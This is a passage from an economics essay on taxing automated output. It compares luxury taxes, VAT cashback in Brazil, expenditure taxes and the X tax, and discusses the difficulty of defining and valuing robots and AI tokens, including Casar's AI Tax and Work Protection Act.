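The American tax became notorious for the harm it supposedly did to boatbuilders. Yacht dealers reported that sales fell by 77 percent in 1991, and the industry put its job losses at 25,000. But a study for Congress's Joint Economic Committee attributed 7,600 lost boatbuilding jobs to the tax, along with 1,470 in aircraft manufacturing and 330 in jewellery. It estimated that the tax on these three goods raised $16.6 million in fiscal year 1991 instead of the expected $31 million, and that the job losses cost the government $24.2 million in unemployment benefits and forgone income tax.

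The tax can hardly explain the whole drop in sales. On a $200,000 yacht it came to $10,000, or 5 percent of the price. For that alone to cut sales by 77 percent, buyers would have had to reduce their purchases by about 15 percent for every 1 percent rise in price. The United States was also in a recession that had begun in July 1990, and boat sales had been falling since the late 1980s.

But yacht buyers had unusually good ways to avoid the tax. It applied only to the first retail sale, so used yachts escaped it. Buyers could also order before January 1991, or keep an old boat another year, hoping Congress would repeal the tax. In August 1993, Congress repealed it on everything except cars. The tax on cars, which had brought in most of the money, lasted until the end of 2002.

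This is close to the earlier invented example in which boatyards bear three quarters of a tax on yachts. A boatyard's owners may be rich, but its carpenters are not, and few other employers need their skills. The tax also fell on one of the less automated luxuries, since much of the work on a yacht is manual.

Canada's formula avoids a sudden jump in tax at the threshold. A car that costs C$120,000 owes C$4,000, which is 20 percent of the C$20,000 above the threshold. A car that costs C$300,000 owes 10 percent of its full price, or C$30,000. In its November 2025 budget, the Canadian government proposed ending the tax on boats and aircraft but keeping it on cars.

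Both countries thus gave up taxing boats and aircraft first. Cars are probably easier to tax because many more people buy them and owners have to register them where they live. A private jet can be based in another country. Without boats and aircraft, the tax reaches fewer of the things that only very rich people buy.

### The larger reforms in India and Indonesia

India's September 2025 reform went further than any luxury tax in a rich country. India had charged its goods and services tax, a form of VAT, at four main rates of 5, 12, 18 and 28 percent, with an extra levy on some goods in the top band. The reform left two main rates, 5 and 18 percent, and created a 40 percent rate for luxuries and harmful goods. Soap, shampoo and toothpaste moved from 18 to 5 percent, and packaged paneer, a fresh cheese, moved to zero.

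India's 40 percent band, which the press called a luxury rate, raised the tax on yachts and private aircraft but lowered it on large sport utility vehicles. Those vehicles had been taxed at 28 percent plus a levy of up to 22 percent, so their total tax fell from as much as 50 percent to 40. Sugary drinks are in the same band because of their effect on health, and most households can afford them. A high top rate is therefore a poor measure of how progressive a reform is. Much of the help for poorer households in India came from lower rates on everyday goods, provided that shops passed the cuts on.

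Indonesia limited a planned VAT increase to luxury goods. A 2021 law required the rate to rise from 11 to 12 percent by January 2025. After protests, President Prabowo Subianto announced on the last day of 2024 that the increase would affect only goods that already carried a separate luxury tax, such as private jets, yachts and very expensive houses. The finance ministry kept the legal rate of 12 percent for everything but applied it to only eleven twelfths of the price of ordinary goods. On an ordinary purchase of 120,000 rupiah, the buyer pays 12 percent of 110,000 rupiah. This comes to 13,200 rupiah, or 11 percent of the full price.

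Indonesian officials had expected a one-percentage-point increase to raise about 75 trillion rupiah a year if it applied to nearly everything, but a few trillion at most if it was limited to luxuries such as yachts. This agrees with the American spending data, in which luxury brands take a tiny share of most budgets. To fund a large dividend from luxury taxes, a state would need either very high rates or a much wider definition of luxury.

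### Cakes, crisps and shortened cars

When two goods are taxed at different rates, sellers have a reason to argue that their product belongs in the lower-rate group. Thomas's review cites evidence that about 20 percent of all VAT disputes in Sweden concerned which rate applied. It also cites an older British study, which found that firms with sales at several rates spent more than twice as much on VAT compliance as firms with a single rate.

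Britain charges no VAT on cakes but the full rate on chocolate-covered biscuits. In 1991 a tribunal ruled that Jaffa Cakes, small discs of sponge topped with orange jelly and chocolate, were cakes and therefore free of VAT. Shops sell them next to the biscuits, and the tribunal accepted that people eat them like biscuits, but it gave more weight to the sponge, which has the ingredients and texture of cake. Jaffa Cakes also go hard when stale, as cakes do, while biscuits go soft.

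The Pringles case had the opposite result. Most food in Britain has a zero rate, but potato crisps and similar products made from potato do not. Procter & Gamble, which then owned the brand, argued that Pringles were different because they contained only about 42 percent potato and were pressed from dough instead of sliced from potatoes. In 2009 the Court of Appeal ruled that they were similar enough to crisps and made from potato, so the full rate applied. About £100 million in past tax and £20 million a year were at stake. How Pringles were made was one of the points in dispute, but only as evidence of what kind of food they were.

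In 2020, a tax authority in the Indian state of Karnataka ruled that frozen parota, a layered flatbread, was not the same kind of food as roti because the buyer had to heat it before eating. It was therefore taxed at 18 percent instead of 5. The 2025 reform ended the dispute by setting a zero rate for all such breads. Legislatures can often settle disputes like this by moving the boundary between rates so that fewer products fall near it.

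Some firms change a product to get a lower tax rate instead of arguing about how it should be taxed. India has long taxed cars more lightly if they are under four metres long and have a small engine. In 2008 Tata Motors shortened its Indigo saloon to just under four metres, mainly by cutting down the boot, and other makers followed with their own short saloons and sport utility vehicles. The 2025 reform kept the four-metre limit, with a rate of 18 percent below it and 40 percent above it, so makers still have a strong incentive to build shorter cars. Buyers who would have preferred a full-sized boot are worse off, and the state gets no revenue from their loss.

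Sweden may soon have to make new distinctions of this kind. In July 2026 its government set up an inquiry into taxing different foods at different rates, to keep "especially necessary" ones cheap once the temporary cut ends, according to the terms of reference in Regeringen's *Differentierad mervärdesskatt på livsmedel* (2026). Different rates would target help better than a low rate on all food only if richer households spend relatively little on the foods taxed at the lower rate. Lobbying is another risk, and Thomas quotes New Zealand economists who found it easier to refuse every exception than to allow some and reject others.

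### Low rates for work that people do

None of these taxes depended on how firms made a good, but a European Union programme came close. From 1999 it let member states try lower VAT rates on certain labour-intensive services, in the hope of creating jobs. It included the Finnish and Dutch cuts for hairdressers. A lower rate on human services changes relative prices in much the same way as a higher rate on machine output.

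When the European Commission assessed reduced VAT rates in nine countries in 2003, it found no clear gain in employment. Little gain would be expected where owners kept the money, as in French restaurants. The Dutch case is stronger evidence because prices fell there, yet *Cheaper and More Haircuts After VAT Cut?* (Jongen, Lejour and Massenz, 2018) found no significant rise in sales or employment.

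The finding from the Dutch tax cut on haircuts is a weak guide to a tax on machine-made bread. The cut made haircuts cheaper, but people need only so many, and hairdressers faced almost no competition from machines. Handmade loaves compete directly with identical machine-made ones, so the effect on bakers' jobs and the waste could both be much larger.

The European rule was simple to apply because it covered named services, so officials did not have to measure how much labour went into them. A state could do the same for automated output by listing, say, driverless taxi rides as machine-made and haircuts as human work. Such a list works as long as nearly all sellers in a category use the same method. Once some salons use robots, robot haircuts also get the low rate unless the legislature amends the list or inspectors check how each salon works.

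A tax on automated output would be harder to enforce by inspection than the taxes in the food cases. The tribunal could examine a Jaffa Cake and see what happened when it went stale, but officials could not tell from two identical loaves whether a person or a machine had baked them, so they would have to rely on the bakery's records. Redesigning a product to avoid the tax would also be cheaper than shortening a car, because a bakery could pay one person to shape the top of each loaf and call the result handmade.

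Price thresholds like the American and Canadian ones avoid this problem, because an invoice shows the price. But they would tend to miss automated luxuries. If building a yacht with robots cuts its price from $150,000 to $90,000, it falls below a $100,000 threshold and isn't taxed, while the same yacht built by hand still is.

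## Making the tax progressive by person instead of by product

A low tax rate on food usually saves rich households at least as much money as poor ones, because rich households buy more food. To avoid this, a state can tax all automated output at one rate and distinguish between buyers instead of goods. Each of the four main ways to do this requires some information about people but no list of luxuries.

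| Design | What the state does | What it must know about each person |
|---|---|---|
| Equal dividend | Taxes all goods at one rate and pays everyone the same sum | That they live in the country, and where to send the money |
| VAT cashback | Refunds part of the VAT to poorer households | Income, family members and usually purchases |
| Personal expenditure tax | Taxes each household's total spending at rising rates | Income, borrowing and saving |
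| X tax | Taxes wages at rising rates and firms at the top rate | Wages |

### Exempting necessities or paying cash

Households A and B from the earlier example spend $20,000 and $100,000 a year. A 10 percent tax on the machine share of everything they buy costs A $1,280 and B $5,200. If the state exempts necessities, it gives up $3,920 in revenue, which saves B $2,800 and A only $1,120.

Suppose the state drops the exemption, collects the $3,920, and pays half of it to each household. Each receives $1,960, so A is $840 better off than under the exemption and B is $840 worse off. The state keeps the same amount either way. The cash also reaches A in full, whereas an exemption helps A only if shops pass it on.

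| Policy | A pays | B pays | State keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on everything | $1,280 | $5,200 | $6,480 |
| 10% on luxuries only | $160 | $2,400 | $2,560 |
| 10% on everything, $1,960 to each household | −$680 | $3,240 | $2,560 |
| 10% on everything, refund of A's tax on necessities | $160 | $5,200 | $5,360 |
| 25.3% on luxuries only | $405 | $6,075 | $6,480 |

In the last row, the state raises the whole $6,480 from luxuries. This requires a rate of about 25.3 percent, and B pays $875 more than under the flat tax. For the same revenue, a tax on luxuries alone is therefore more progressive than a flat tax with no dividend, which complicates the case for cash.

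But a 25.3 percent rate encourages avoidance. A seller who gets a product onto the list of necessities avoids the whole tax, and B has more reason to buy luxuries abroad. The state could collect the same net amounts, $405 from A and $6,075 from B, with a flat tax of about 14.5 percent and a payment of about $1,450 to each household. With the price elasticities from the earlier examples, 0.4 for necessities and 1.6 for luxuries, the deadweight loss would be about $285 a year instead of $525.

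The dividend requires so little information because everyone gets the same amount. People don't have to prove that they are poor to get it, and they don't lose it by earning more.

Iran tried something similar in December 2010. It cut the subsidies that had kept fuel and bread cheap and paid nearly every citizen 455,000 rials a month, then about $45. The government put the first payments into bank accounts before it raised prices. The monthly payment then stayed the same for more than a decade while prices rose many times over. A dividend set as a share of the revenue from a percentage tax would have grown with prices.

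### Brazil's cashback

Brazil has chosen to refund tax to poorer households. Its 2023 reform replaces several taxes on goods and services with two VATs, one federal and one for states and municipalities. The Câmara dos Deputados' *Lei Complementar 214* (2025) sets the rules for refunding part of both taxes.

A family qualifies if it is on the national register for social programmes and its monthly income per person is no more than half the minimum wage. This limit is currently R$820.50, according to Yano (2026) in *Como vai funcionar o cashback previsto na reforma tributária*. Enrolment is automatic for registered families.

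The family gets back all of the federal VAT on electricity, water, sewerage, piped gas, telecommunications and small gas cylinders, and 20 percent of it on most other purchases. From 2029 it also gets back 20 percent of the state and municipal VAT. It gets no refund on goods that carry a separate tax on harmful products, such as cigarettes, alcohol and sugary drinks.

Suppose the federal rate is 10 percent and a family spends R$100 on electricity and R$400 on other taxed goods, before tax. It pays R$50 in federal VAT and gets R$18 back, R$10 for the electricity and R$8 for the other goods. The electricity company takes the R$10 off the bill. For the other goods, the tax authority adds up the invoices that carry a family member's taxpayer number, and the family must receive the money within 25 days of the calculation.

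Where this works badly, officials may estimate the refund. They use a household survey to find the share of income that families in each income band pay in VAT, then apply that share to each family's income. If the share is 8 percent and a family has an income of R$2,000 a month, the estimated tax is R$160, and a 20 percent refund is R$32.

The law is also meant to encourage families to ask for invoices, which make it harder for shops to hide sales. The incentive looks weak for most goods, because with a 10 percent VAT an invoice earns the family 2 percent of the price, while a stall that charges no VAT may be up to 10 percent cheaper. Families who buy mostly from such stalls will get little back through invoices, although they also pay less tax.

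The government expects to return R$10 billion in 2027. Yano reports that up to 73 million people could benefit, which is about R$137 each for the year. ICL Notícias' *Cashback da reforma tributária dará novo reajuste ao Bolsa Família em 2027* (2026) puts the number of families at 28 million, so the average would be about R$30 a month per family. This is a modest sum, and a family loses all of it if its income rises just above the limit, which would not happen with an equal dividend.

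Refunds on the federal tax are due to start in January 2027, together with the tax itself, but in early December 2026 the date was still uncertain. In November the finance ministry had refused to postpone the new tax to 2028, despite pressure from business (Verenicz, 2026, *Governo descarta adiar reforma tributária para 2028 e promete adaptação sem multas*). The head of the tax authority, Robinson Barreirinhas, then told the Senate that a year's delay would take the R$10 billion in refunds away from poor families (Borges, 2026, *Reforma tributária deve devolver R$ 10 bilhões em cashback aos mais pobres*). Machado da Costa (2026) reported in *O dilema bilionário do governo* that by 2 December the government itself was divided over the January start.

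Other Latin American governments already pay refunds of this kind. Colombia pays a fixed sum to poor households and some older people. Ecuador refunds VAT to people over 65 and people with disabilities, based on invoices that carry their identity number. The Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul combines a fixed payment with one that depends on invoices.

A state could use any of these methods with a tax on machine-made goods if shops collect it at the final sale. If the state taxes a bakery's robots instead, the receipt for a loaf doesn't show how much of the price comes from the tax. A fixed payment would still work, because it doesn't depend on what the family bought.

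### Taxing each household's total spending

A personal expenditure tax applies to everything a household spends in a year. The household doesn't have to keep its receipts, because the state can calculate

spending = income + borrowing + withdrawals from savings − new saving − debt repayments.

*Consumption Taxes and the Constitution* (2026) compares a tax on household spending to an income tax that lets people deduct saving but counts borrowed money as income. If a household earns $150,000 and saves $50,000, its taxable spending is $100,000. If it also borrows $30,000 to buy a boat, its taxable spending is $130,000.

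An 8.1 percent tax on spending above $20,000 would raise all of the $6,480 from B. It is more progressive than the luxury tax and has a much lower rate. The state could add higher brackets for people who spend more than B. However, the tax also covers handmade goods, so it's a tax on automated output only to the extent that machines make what people buy.

The economist Nicholas Kaldor made the case for such a tax in *An Expenditure Tax* (1955). Someone with a large fortune and little taxable income can live well while paying hardly any income tax, but would pay an expenditure tax on what they spend. Robert Frank proposed the same kind of tax to slow the competition for status. With a top rate of 100 percent, a $1 million extension to a mansion would cost the owner $2 million.

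India adopted an expenditure tax on Kaldor's advice in its 1957 budget, along with a wealth tax. Taraporevala (1957), in *Wealth and Expenditure Taxes*, called both taxes novel and expected them to have far-reaching effects, but the expenditure tax had very little effect. It lapsed for two years from 1962, and the finance minister, Sachindra Chaudhuri, abolished it for good in 1966. Chaudhuri (1966), in *Budget Speech 1966-67*, told parliament that it brought in about 6 million rupees a year, too little to justify the work for officials and the inconvenience for taxpayers. That was roughly 0.03 percent of the government's tax receipts in 1965–66, which were about 19 billion rupees according to the Comptroller and Auditor General of India.

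Chaudhuri still thought replacing the income tax with a tax on spending was sound in principle, because it would encourage saving. But the income tax brought in too much money to give up, and assessing people's spending was too difficult. In the same budget, he raised the duty on all but the coarser kinds of cotton yarn and expected 72 million rupees from it, twelve times the yield of the expenditure tax. His officials could collect a duty on fine cloth from the mills without knowing anything about the people who wore it.

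Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, introduced a similar tax in 1959, also after advice from Kaldor. Its *Personal Tax Act* (1959) gave a couple with two children an allowance of 27,000 rupees and taxed their spending above that at graduated rates. A family could spread a large purchase over five years so that it didn't push them into a higher bracket.

The law also exempted 32 kinds of spending, including medical bills, lawyers' fees, up to 3,000 rupees for a wedding and one pilgrimage abroad in a lifetime. Taxpayers had to prove each exempt expense to the tax commissioner. Jewellery and improvements to property were also exempt, presumably because they hold their value, so a family could have bought diamonds or extended its mansion without paying expenditure tax. But it had to count the rental value of its house as spending every year. The tax ended in 1963.

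A list of exclusions brings back some of the disputes that a tax on total spending is supposed to avoid, such as whether a painting is a purchase or an investment. But neither country tested the tax that Chaudhuri thought sound in principle, because both kept their income tax and added a small tax on the spending of a few rich families. A modern tax authority also gets much of the necessary information from banks and brokers, though cash, foreign accounts and valuables would remain hard to trace.

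### The X tax

The economist David Bradford designed the X tax in 1986 to make a consumption tax progressive without requiring households to report their savings. He started from Robert Hall and Alvin Rabushka's flat tax proposal. The X tax relies on the accounting identity that a country's consumption equals its wages plus the cash flow of its businesses, as Alan Viard explains in *Here's How to Replace the Income Tax*, an interview with Schulz (2012). A VAT taxes both parts together at one rate, while the X tax taxes them separately.

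Firms pay tax on their sales minus materials, new equipment and wages. Workers pay tax on their wages above an allowance that depends on family size, as the Tax Policy Center (2024) describes. The tax rate on wages rises with earnings until it reaches the rate that firms pay.

Of the loaf's $4.00 price, $1.60 goes to wages and $2.40 to capital. If firms pay a 30 percent rate and buy no new equipment that year, they owe 72 cents on the capital part. If half of the wages go to people below the allowance and half to people in the top bracket, the workers owe 24 cents. The total is 96 cents, compared with $1.20 if everyone paid 30 percent.

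The tax does not discourage firms from buying machines. At a 30 percent rate, a bakery that buys a $10,000 oven deducts the full price at once and saves $3,000 in tax. The state has in effect paid for 30 percent of the oven, and it later collects 30 percent of what the oven earns. An oven that was just worth buying before the tax is therefore still worth buying.

An economist who described both designs to the Dallas Fed saw some advantages in a personal expenditure tax but preferred the X tax. The X tax is easier to run because employers already report wages and households would not have to report interest, dividends, loans or savings. No country has adopted it. According to the Tax Policy Center's *A New Look at an Old Consumption Tax*, the idea never attracted much attention outside tax policy circles, although Viard and Robert Carroll tried to revive it in a 2012 book. The commentary also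 raises doubts about how the tax would treat international trade and financial services. A bank, for example, earns much of its money from the gap between the interest it charges and pays, which is not an ordinary sale.

Other reforms could introduce parts of the X tax. Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel*, opposes special taxes on AI but would let companies deduct all their spending on capital and labour. The corporate tax would then fall on profits above the normal return, which is close to how the X tax treats firms. Senator Ben Cardin proposed a different progressive system, which combined a new consumption tax with an income tax that most people would no longer have to pay, the Tax Foundation reports.

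Automation would weaken the X tax's progressivity, which comes entirely from its lower rates on wages. Those rates can make a large difference when wages make up 40 percent of a loaf's price. If the machine share rises to 95 percent, they apply to only 5 percent of the price, and firms pay the top rate on almost all the rest. The X tax would then work much like a single-rate VAT, and the state would need a dividend to make the system progressive. A personal expenditure tax would avoid this problem because its rates depend on how much people spend, not on where they got the money.

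### The case for keeping exemptions

A payment can miss people who have no bank account or fixed address, or who never joined the register, while tax relief on bread reaches everyone who buys it in a taxed shop. In the two-household example, the dividend is worth $1,960 to A and the exemption $1,120. Households like A would gain as a group from replacing the exemption with the dividend as long as more than 57 percent of them received it, but each one that didn't would lose $1,120, or 5.6 percent of its spending. A state with poor records might do better to keep some exemptions, at least until its payments reach nearly everyone.

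A later government can also cut the payments and keep the tax. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982, and in 2016 the governor vetoed about half of it during a budget crisis. Legislatures can also repeal exemptions, but they have to vote openly to tax food, while a fixed dividend loses value through inflation if they do nothing. Brazil's law offers some protection because it subtracts the refunds from tax revenue instead of treating them as spending, and it sets the minimum percentages, though a future legislature could change it.

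Privacy is a good reason to prefer some of these designs over others. With a cashback based on invoices, the state learns what poor families buy, while richer families can keep their purchases private. Brazil's law allows the data to be used only for running the refunds and for related research with anonymous records. Families can leave the scheme, but they then lose the refunds. Ceylon's taxpayers had to show officials their medical bills. An equal dividend avoids the problem because the state learns nothing about what anyone earns or buys.

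Voters' distrust may be the hardest objection to answer. The example's flat 14.5 percent tax would raise the price of necessities by about 10 percent, and voters would have to trust that the dividend will keep arriving. Paying the dividend before the tax starts, as Iran did, would probably help.

Brazil's legislators combined cashback with a zero rate on a list of basic foods. The zero rate helps families who never register for cashback, but it also saves rich shoppers money. Legislators found it hard to limit tax relief to those foods. The same law cuts rates by 60 percent on many other foods, medicines and education, and by 30 percent on the services of 18 professions, including lawyers, architects and economists.

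## Defining and valuing automated output

A tax aimed at automated output requires a legal definition of that output and, if the rate is a percentage, a price to apply the rate to. A state that instead taxes everything at one rate and pays a dividend does not need to determine what machines made.

### Robots, tokens and products made mainly by machines

Douglas Holtz-Eakin, an economist and former director of the Congressional Budget Office, doubts that anyone can define what would be taxed. "What counts as one robot?" he asks in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI* (2026). He thinks a token is no easier to define, since software can divide and rearrange data without limit. Pasquale Tridico, a member of the European Parliament who wants Europe to tax AI, admitted that he did not know how. The Tax Foundation points out that some proposals cover only new tools such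 as language models, while others cover any type of automation.

Three hard cases show how far apart the possible definitions are.

| Taxed unit | Harvester with built-in software | Lawyer who drafts with AI | Cup factory with three workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot | Yes, if it steers itself | No | Only the arms that stack the cups |
| A token | Probably none | A few dollars' worth | None |
| An AI service | Only if the software has its own price | The AI subscription, not the legal advice | No |
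| A product made mainly by machines | The grain, probably | Depends on the measure | Yes |

The International Organization for Standardization defines a robot, roughly, as a programmed mechanism that moves or handles things with some autonomy. A harvester that steers itself probably qualifies, but an older one with a driver does not, even though harvesters had replaced most harvest workers long before they contained software. A program that writes contracts is not a robot under this definition because it has no moving parts. Rebelo and colleagues define a robot as any input that replaces routine workers, which fits the purpose of the tax better but is hard to apply, because a tax inspector cannot tell whom a machine replaced by looking at it.

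Yanis Varoufakis, an economist and former Greek finance minister, raised a different problem in a 2017 essay, *A Tax on Robots?*. If the state taxes robots when companies buy them, manufacturers will build the taxed part into other machinery. Suppose a harvester costs $450,000 and its self-driving software costs $50,000. A 10 percent tax on the software would be $5,000. But if the maker sells the two as one machine for $500,000, the software has no separate price to tax. Varoufakis concluded that the state must either drop the tax or extend it to all capital goods. Extending it would raise the tax on this harvester to $50,000 and bring back the waste that comes from taxing business inputs. He preferred to pay everyone a dividend out of the returns on all capital.

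Tokens are easier to count than robots, at least where a company sells them. Casar argues in The American Prospect that AI companies already track usage to bill their largest customers. This answers part of Holtz-Eakin's objection, but each company chooses its own unit. Casar's bill defines tokens as discrete units of data, according to Leddy. That definition, read broadly, could include a pixel or a moisture reading from the harvester.

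Whether something is made "mainly by machines" depends on what one measures. Suppose a lawyer charges $1,000 for a contract, uses $5 of AI to write nine tenths of the words, and spends two hours checking them. The contract is mainly machine-made if one counts words, but mainly the lawyer's work if one counts payment, since the AI company receives half a percent of the fee.

The number of workers is also a poor guide to whether a product is machine-made. Three people might make 100 million plastic cups a year, or 20 handmade watches. A legislature could instead call a product machine-made if wages are less than half of the firm's value added. Suppose a factory has sales of $10 million, value added of $3 million and a wage bill of $1.4 million, or 47 percent of value added. A 10 percent tax on its sales would be $1 million. If the factory hires two people at $50,000 each to do nothing, wages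 reach 50 percent and it owes no tax. A rate that rises gradually as the wage share falls would remove this jump, but officials would then have to calculate the share for every product.

Another approach defines automation by its effect on jobs. Ramzanali lists a layoff tax and a surcharge on employers for displaced workers, neither of which requires a definition of a machine. However, a company that starts out with robots and three employees never lays anyone off, so it pays nothing, while the older competitor it undercuts pays for every worker it lays off.

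A VAT on all goods avoids the need to define and value automated output, but it also taxes handmade goods. That seems a small drawback if the aim is revenue and fairness between buyers, and it makes the tax slightly more progressive because richer households spend a larger share of their money on human labour. The drawback is serious if the aim is to protect jobs, because the tax gives buyers no reason to choose the handmade version.

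A luxury rate makes every definition harder to defend because producers gain more by avoiding it. At a 10 percent rate, the maker of a $20,000 household robot saves $2,000 if the robot is legally classified as an ordinary, untaxed appliance. At a 40 percent rate, the maker saves $8,000.

### A tax per token

The investor Mark Cuban proposed in May 2026 that AI companies pay a federal tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens, Digital Today reports. A 50-cent tax would be 5 percent of the price of a model that costs $10 per million tokens and 50 percent of the price of one that costs $1. The percentage would also vary within a single model that has more than one price, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which had three in November 2026, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

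| Type of token | Price per million | 50-cent tax as a share of the price |
|---|---|---|
| Output, which the model writes | $40.00 | 1.25% |
| New input, which it reads | $8.00 | 6.25% |
| Cached input, which it has recently read | $0.40 | 125% |

An AI agent that works on a long document may read the same text hundreds of times. Most of its tokens would then be the cheapest kind, and the tax could more than double their cost.

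Tom Steyer, then a candidate for governor of California, proposed a tax of "a fraction of a cent for every unit of data" but gave no figure. If the unit is a token, even a hundredth of a cent is $100 per million tokens, far more than any of Astra's prices. Steyer's campaign told Bloomberg that the tax would apply to large companies' use of AI and not to consumers. Korinek and Lockwood recommend the reverse, taxing only final users.

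Prices have fallen unevenly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that the token price of cheap models halves about every 1.1 years, while flagship models show no clear trend because models that reason at length before answering cost far more. OpenAI's recent prices fit this pattern. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra cost $50 per million output tokens in September 2026, compared with $20 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's successor cost $40 two months later.

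If Du's trend continues, a 50-cent tax on a $1 model would equal the model's price after 13 months and would be sixteen times the price after five and a half years. The same tax might stay at a few percent of a flagship model's price. A fixed tax per token therefore falls more heavily on cheap models than on expensive ones, which is the opposite of a luxury tax.

Estimates of how fast AI gets cheaper vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Du estimates that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, or roughly threefold a year. The research group Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed score on a test fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. The price of matching GPT-4's performance on a set of PhD-level science questions, for instance, fell 40-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the cost of a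 correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and about threefold on another. Dave Friedman's earlier figure, a two-hundredfold fall each year, is plausible for a fixed level of performance but much too fast for the average price of a token. A fixed tax would still become outdated, but more slowly than Friedman suggests.

### Why token counts differ

Every language model has a tokenizer, a program that cuts text into tokens. One tokenizer may keep "harvester" whole while another splits it into three pieces. Irwin and colleagues point out that the token count for the same sentence also varies between languages, so a fixed tax per token could charge some speakers more than others for the same request. They would set separate rates for different model families and languages.

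Models also need different numbers of tokens for the same work. In September, GPT-6 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's general index at about 40 percent of the cost per task. The two models had the same list price (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*), so most of the cost difference probably came from the number and type of tokens each used. A tax per token would be higher for the less economical model, even when the work was equally good.

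This weakens an argument that Irwin and colleagues make against taxing computing operations instead of tokens. They reason that if a company improves its model so that the same 1,000 tokens take half as many operations, a tax on operations falls by half although the output displaces just as much human work. But a token tax would also fall by half if a company got the same result from half as many tokens, because neither unit measures output.

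A per-token tax also rewards false counts. A company can cut the same text into tokens in several valid ways and report the lowest number. It can leave out the hidden tokens that a model uses to reason before it answers, or claim to have run a different model. Irwin and colleagues want the cloud companies that run the models to check in three stages:

1. The cloud company verifies the reported count from its own logs, without seeing inside the model.
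2. If that fails, the AI company pays a standard charge based on average use of that type of model. The idea comes from Norway's taxation of oil.
3. As a last resort, outside auditors examine the model itself.

They concede that nobody can yet do the first two reliably, so for now the state would have to inspect the models, which raises concerns about trade secrets.

Much of the effort put into token counts seems unnecessary under the proposed percentage tax, because the inspector needs only the customer's invoice. Token counts matter when there is no invoice, such as when a company gives its AI away or uses it internally.

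### Casar's higher of two measures

Casar's bill, the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, allows for both situations. Under the bill now before the U.S. Congress, a company that develops, modifies or sells access to a large AI model would owe the higher of two amounts each year:

- 2 percent of the market value of the tokens its models process
- 3 percent of its revenue from AI services, including certain deals with related companies

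These rates apply while unemployment is at or below 5 percent, as measured by U-4, which includes people who have stopped looking for work because they believe no job is available. Both rates rise by formula when U-4 exceeds 5 percent. All the money would pay for a new agency, the Work Protection Administration, which would fund jobs in areas such as childcare and housing. The bill exempts some research and nonprofit uses, and the Treasury could suspend the tax in a national emergency.

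In a New York Times interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog, Casar said that taxing the higher amount keeps companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token. But the token measure is already a percentage of value, so a company that doubled both the length and the price of its tokens would owe the same. Taxing the higher amount does more to tax AI that a company doesn't sell.

Suppose a company's models process tokens worth $100 million at market prices. If the company sells them all, 3 percent of revenue is $3 million and 2 percent of token value is $2 million, so it pays the larger amount, $3 million. If it sells $60 million worth and gives away the rest, 3 percent of revenue is $1.8 million, so it pays $2 million under the token measure. At the starting rates, the token measure determines the tax only when a company gives away or keeps for itself more than a third of what its models produce.

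To tax a company's unsold tokens, somebody must decide what they are worth. This is fairly easy if the company sells the same model to customers, but a model that it keeps for its own research has no market price.

The starting rates are low. According to the AI Daily Brief, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, once suggested a 3 percent levy on AI revenue. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, has said the company would accept 10 percent. Announcing the bill in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), the Office of Rep. Greg Casar said the tax would help cancel the tax break companies get when they automate a job. At 3 percent, it would cancel very little of that break, because a company that replaces an employee on $50,000 with $10,000 of AI services saves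 $3,825 in payroll tax and would pay at most $300 more for the AI.

According to Gordon and Patel, a tax that sharply reduces the use of AI shrinks its own base, while one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down. Casar's formula starts closer to a revenue tax but could do more to slow AI if unemployment rose far enough.

The U.S. Congress record shows that Casar introduced the bill on 6 August 2026 and that the House sent it to the Education and Workforce Committee and the Ways and Means Committee. The House has not voted on it, and it will lapse in January like other pending bills.

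### Free services and payment with data

Many people use a chatbot or a social network without paying. A percentage tax on a price of zero is zero, yet the service may be one of the most automated things they consume.

If advertising pays for a service, a VAT taxes the service indirectly through the price of the advertised goods. Suppose a free chatbot earns $20 a year per user from shoe advertisements, and the shoe company recovers the $20 through its prices. The company claims back the VAT on its advertising, but its customers pay VAT on the full price of the shoes, including the part that covers the advertising. At a 10 percent rate, the state receives $2 from that part. The shoe buyers pay this tax even if they never use the chatbot, and the rate depends on the advertised product rather than the service. If the state taxes expensive handbags at 40 percent, it collects the luxury rate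 on the cost of handbag advertising, even when that advertising funds a service that poor people use every day.

Italy has tried to tax the exchange between users and platforms directly. Its tax authorities argue that people who register with a social network barter their personal data for access, which makes registration subject to VAT. They claimed about €888 million from Meta, €140 million from LinkedIn and €12.5 million from X, and the companies appealed in 2025.

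Even if the legal argument is right, the state needs to put a value on the data. It could use the platform's advertising revenue per user, the cost of running the service, or the price of a version without advertisements. These can give very different answers. If officials settled on €50 a year, Italy's 22 percent VAT would come to €11 per user. Users pay the platform no money, so it has no bill to add the €11 to and would probably pay the tax itself at first. If VAT on advertised goods already covers the cost of the advertising, a VAT on the data would tax some of the same value again.

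Casar's token measure would apply to a free chatbot without putting a price on anyone's data, because it values what the model processes. It would not cover a social network that ranks posts with software whose work nobody counts in tokens, unless the courts read "discrete units of data" very broadly.

A luxury rate gives companies more reason to shift revenue away from the taxed price. Suppose a premium AI subscription costs $200 a month and the state taxes it at 25 percent. The company could charge $100 and recover the difference through advertisements or data, which would halve the luxury tax on each subscription. Under a low uniform rate, it would gain much less from the switch.

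### AI inside other products

Phones, cars and word processors now contain AI that buyers do not pay for separately, so household purchases raise the same problem as Varoufakis's harvester. Suppose a word processor costs $8 a month, an AI assistant costs $12, and the company sells both together for $20.

| How the company divides the $20 | 10% on everything | 10% on the word processor, 25% on AI |
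|---|---|---|
| $8 for the word processor, $12 for AI | $2.00 | $3.80 |
| $19 for the word processor, $1 for AI | $2.00 | $2.15 |

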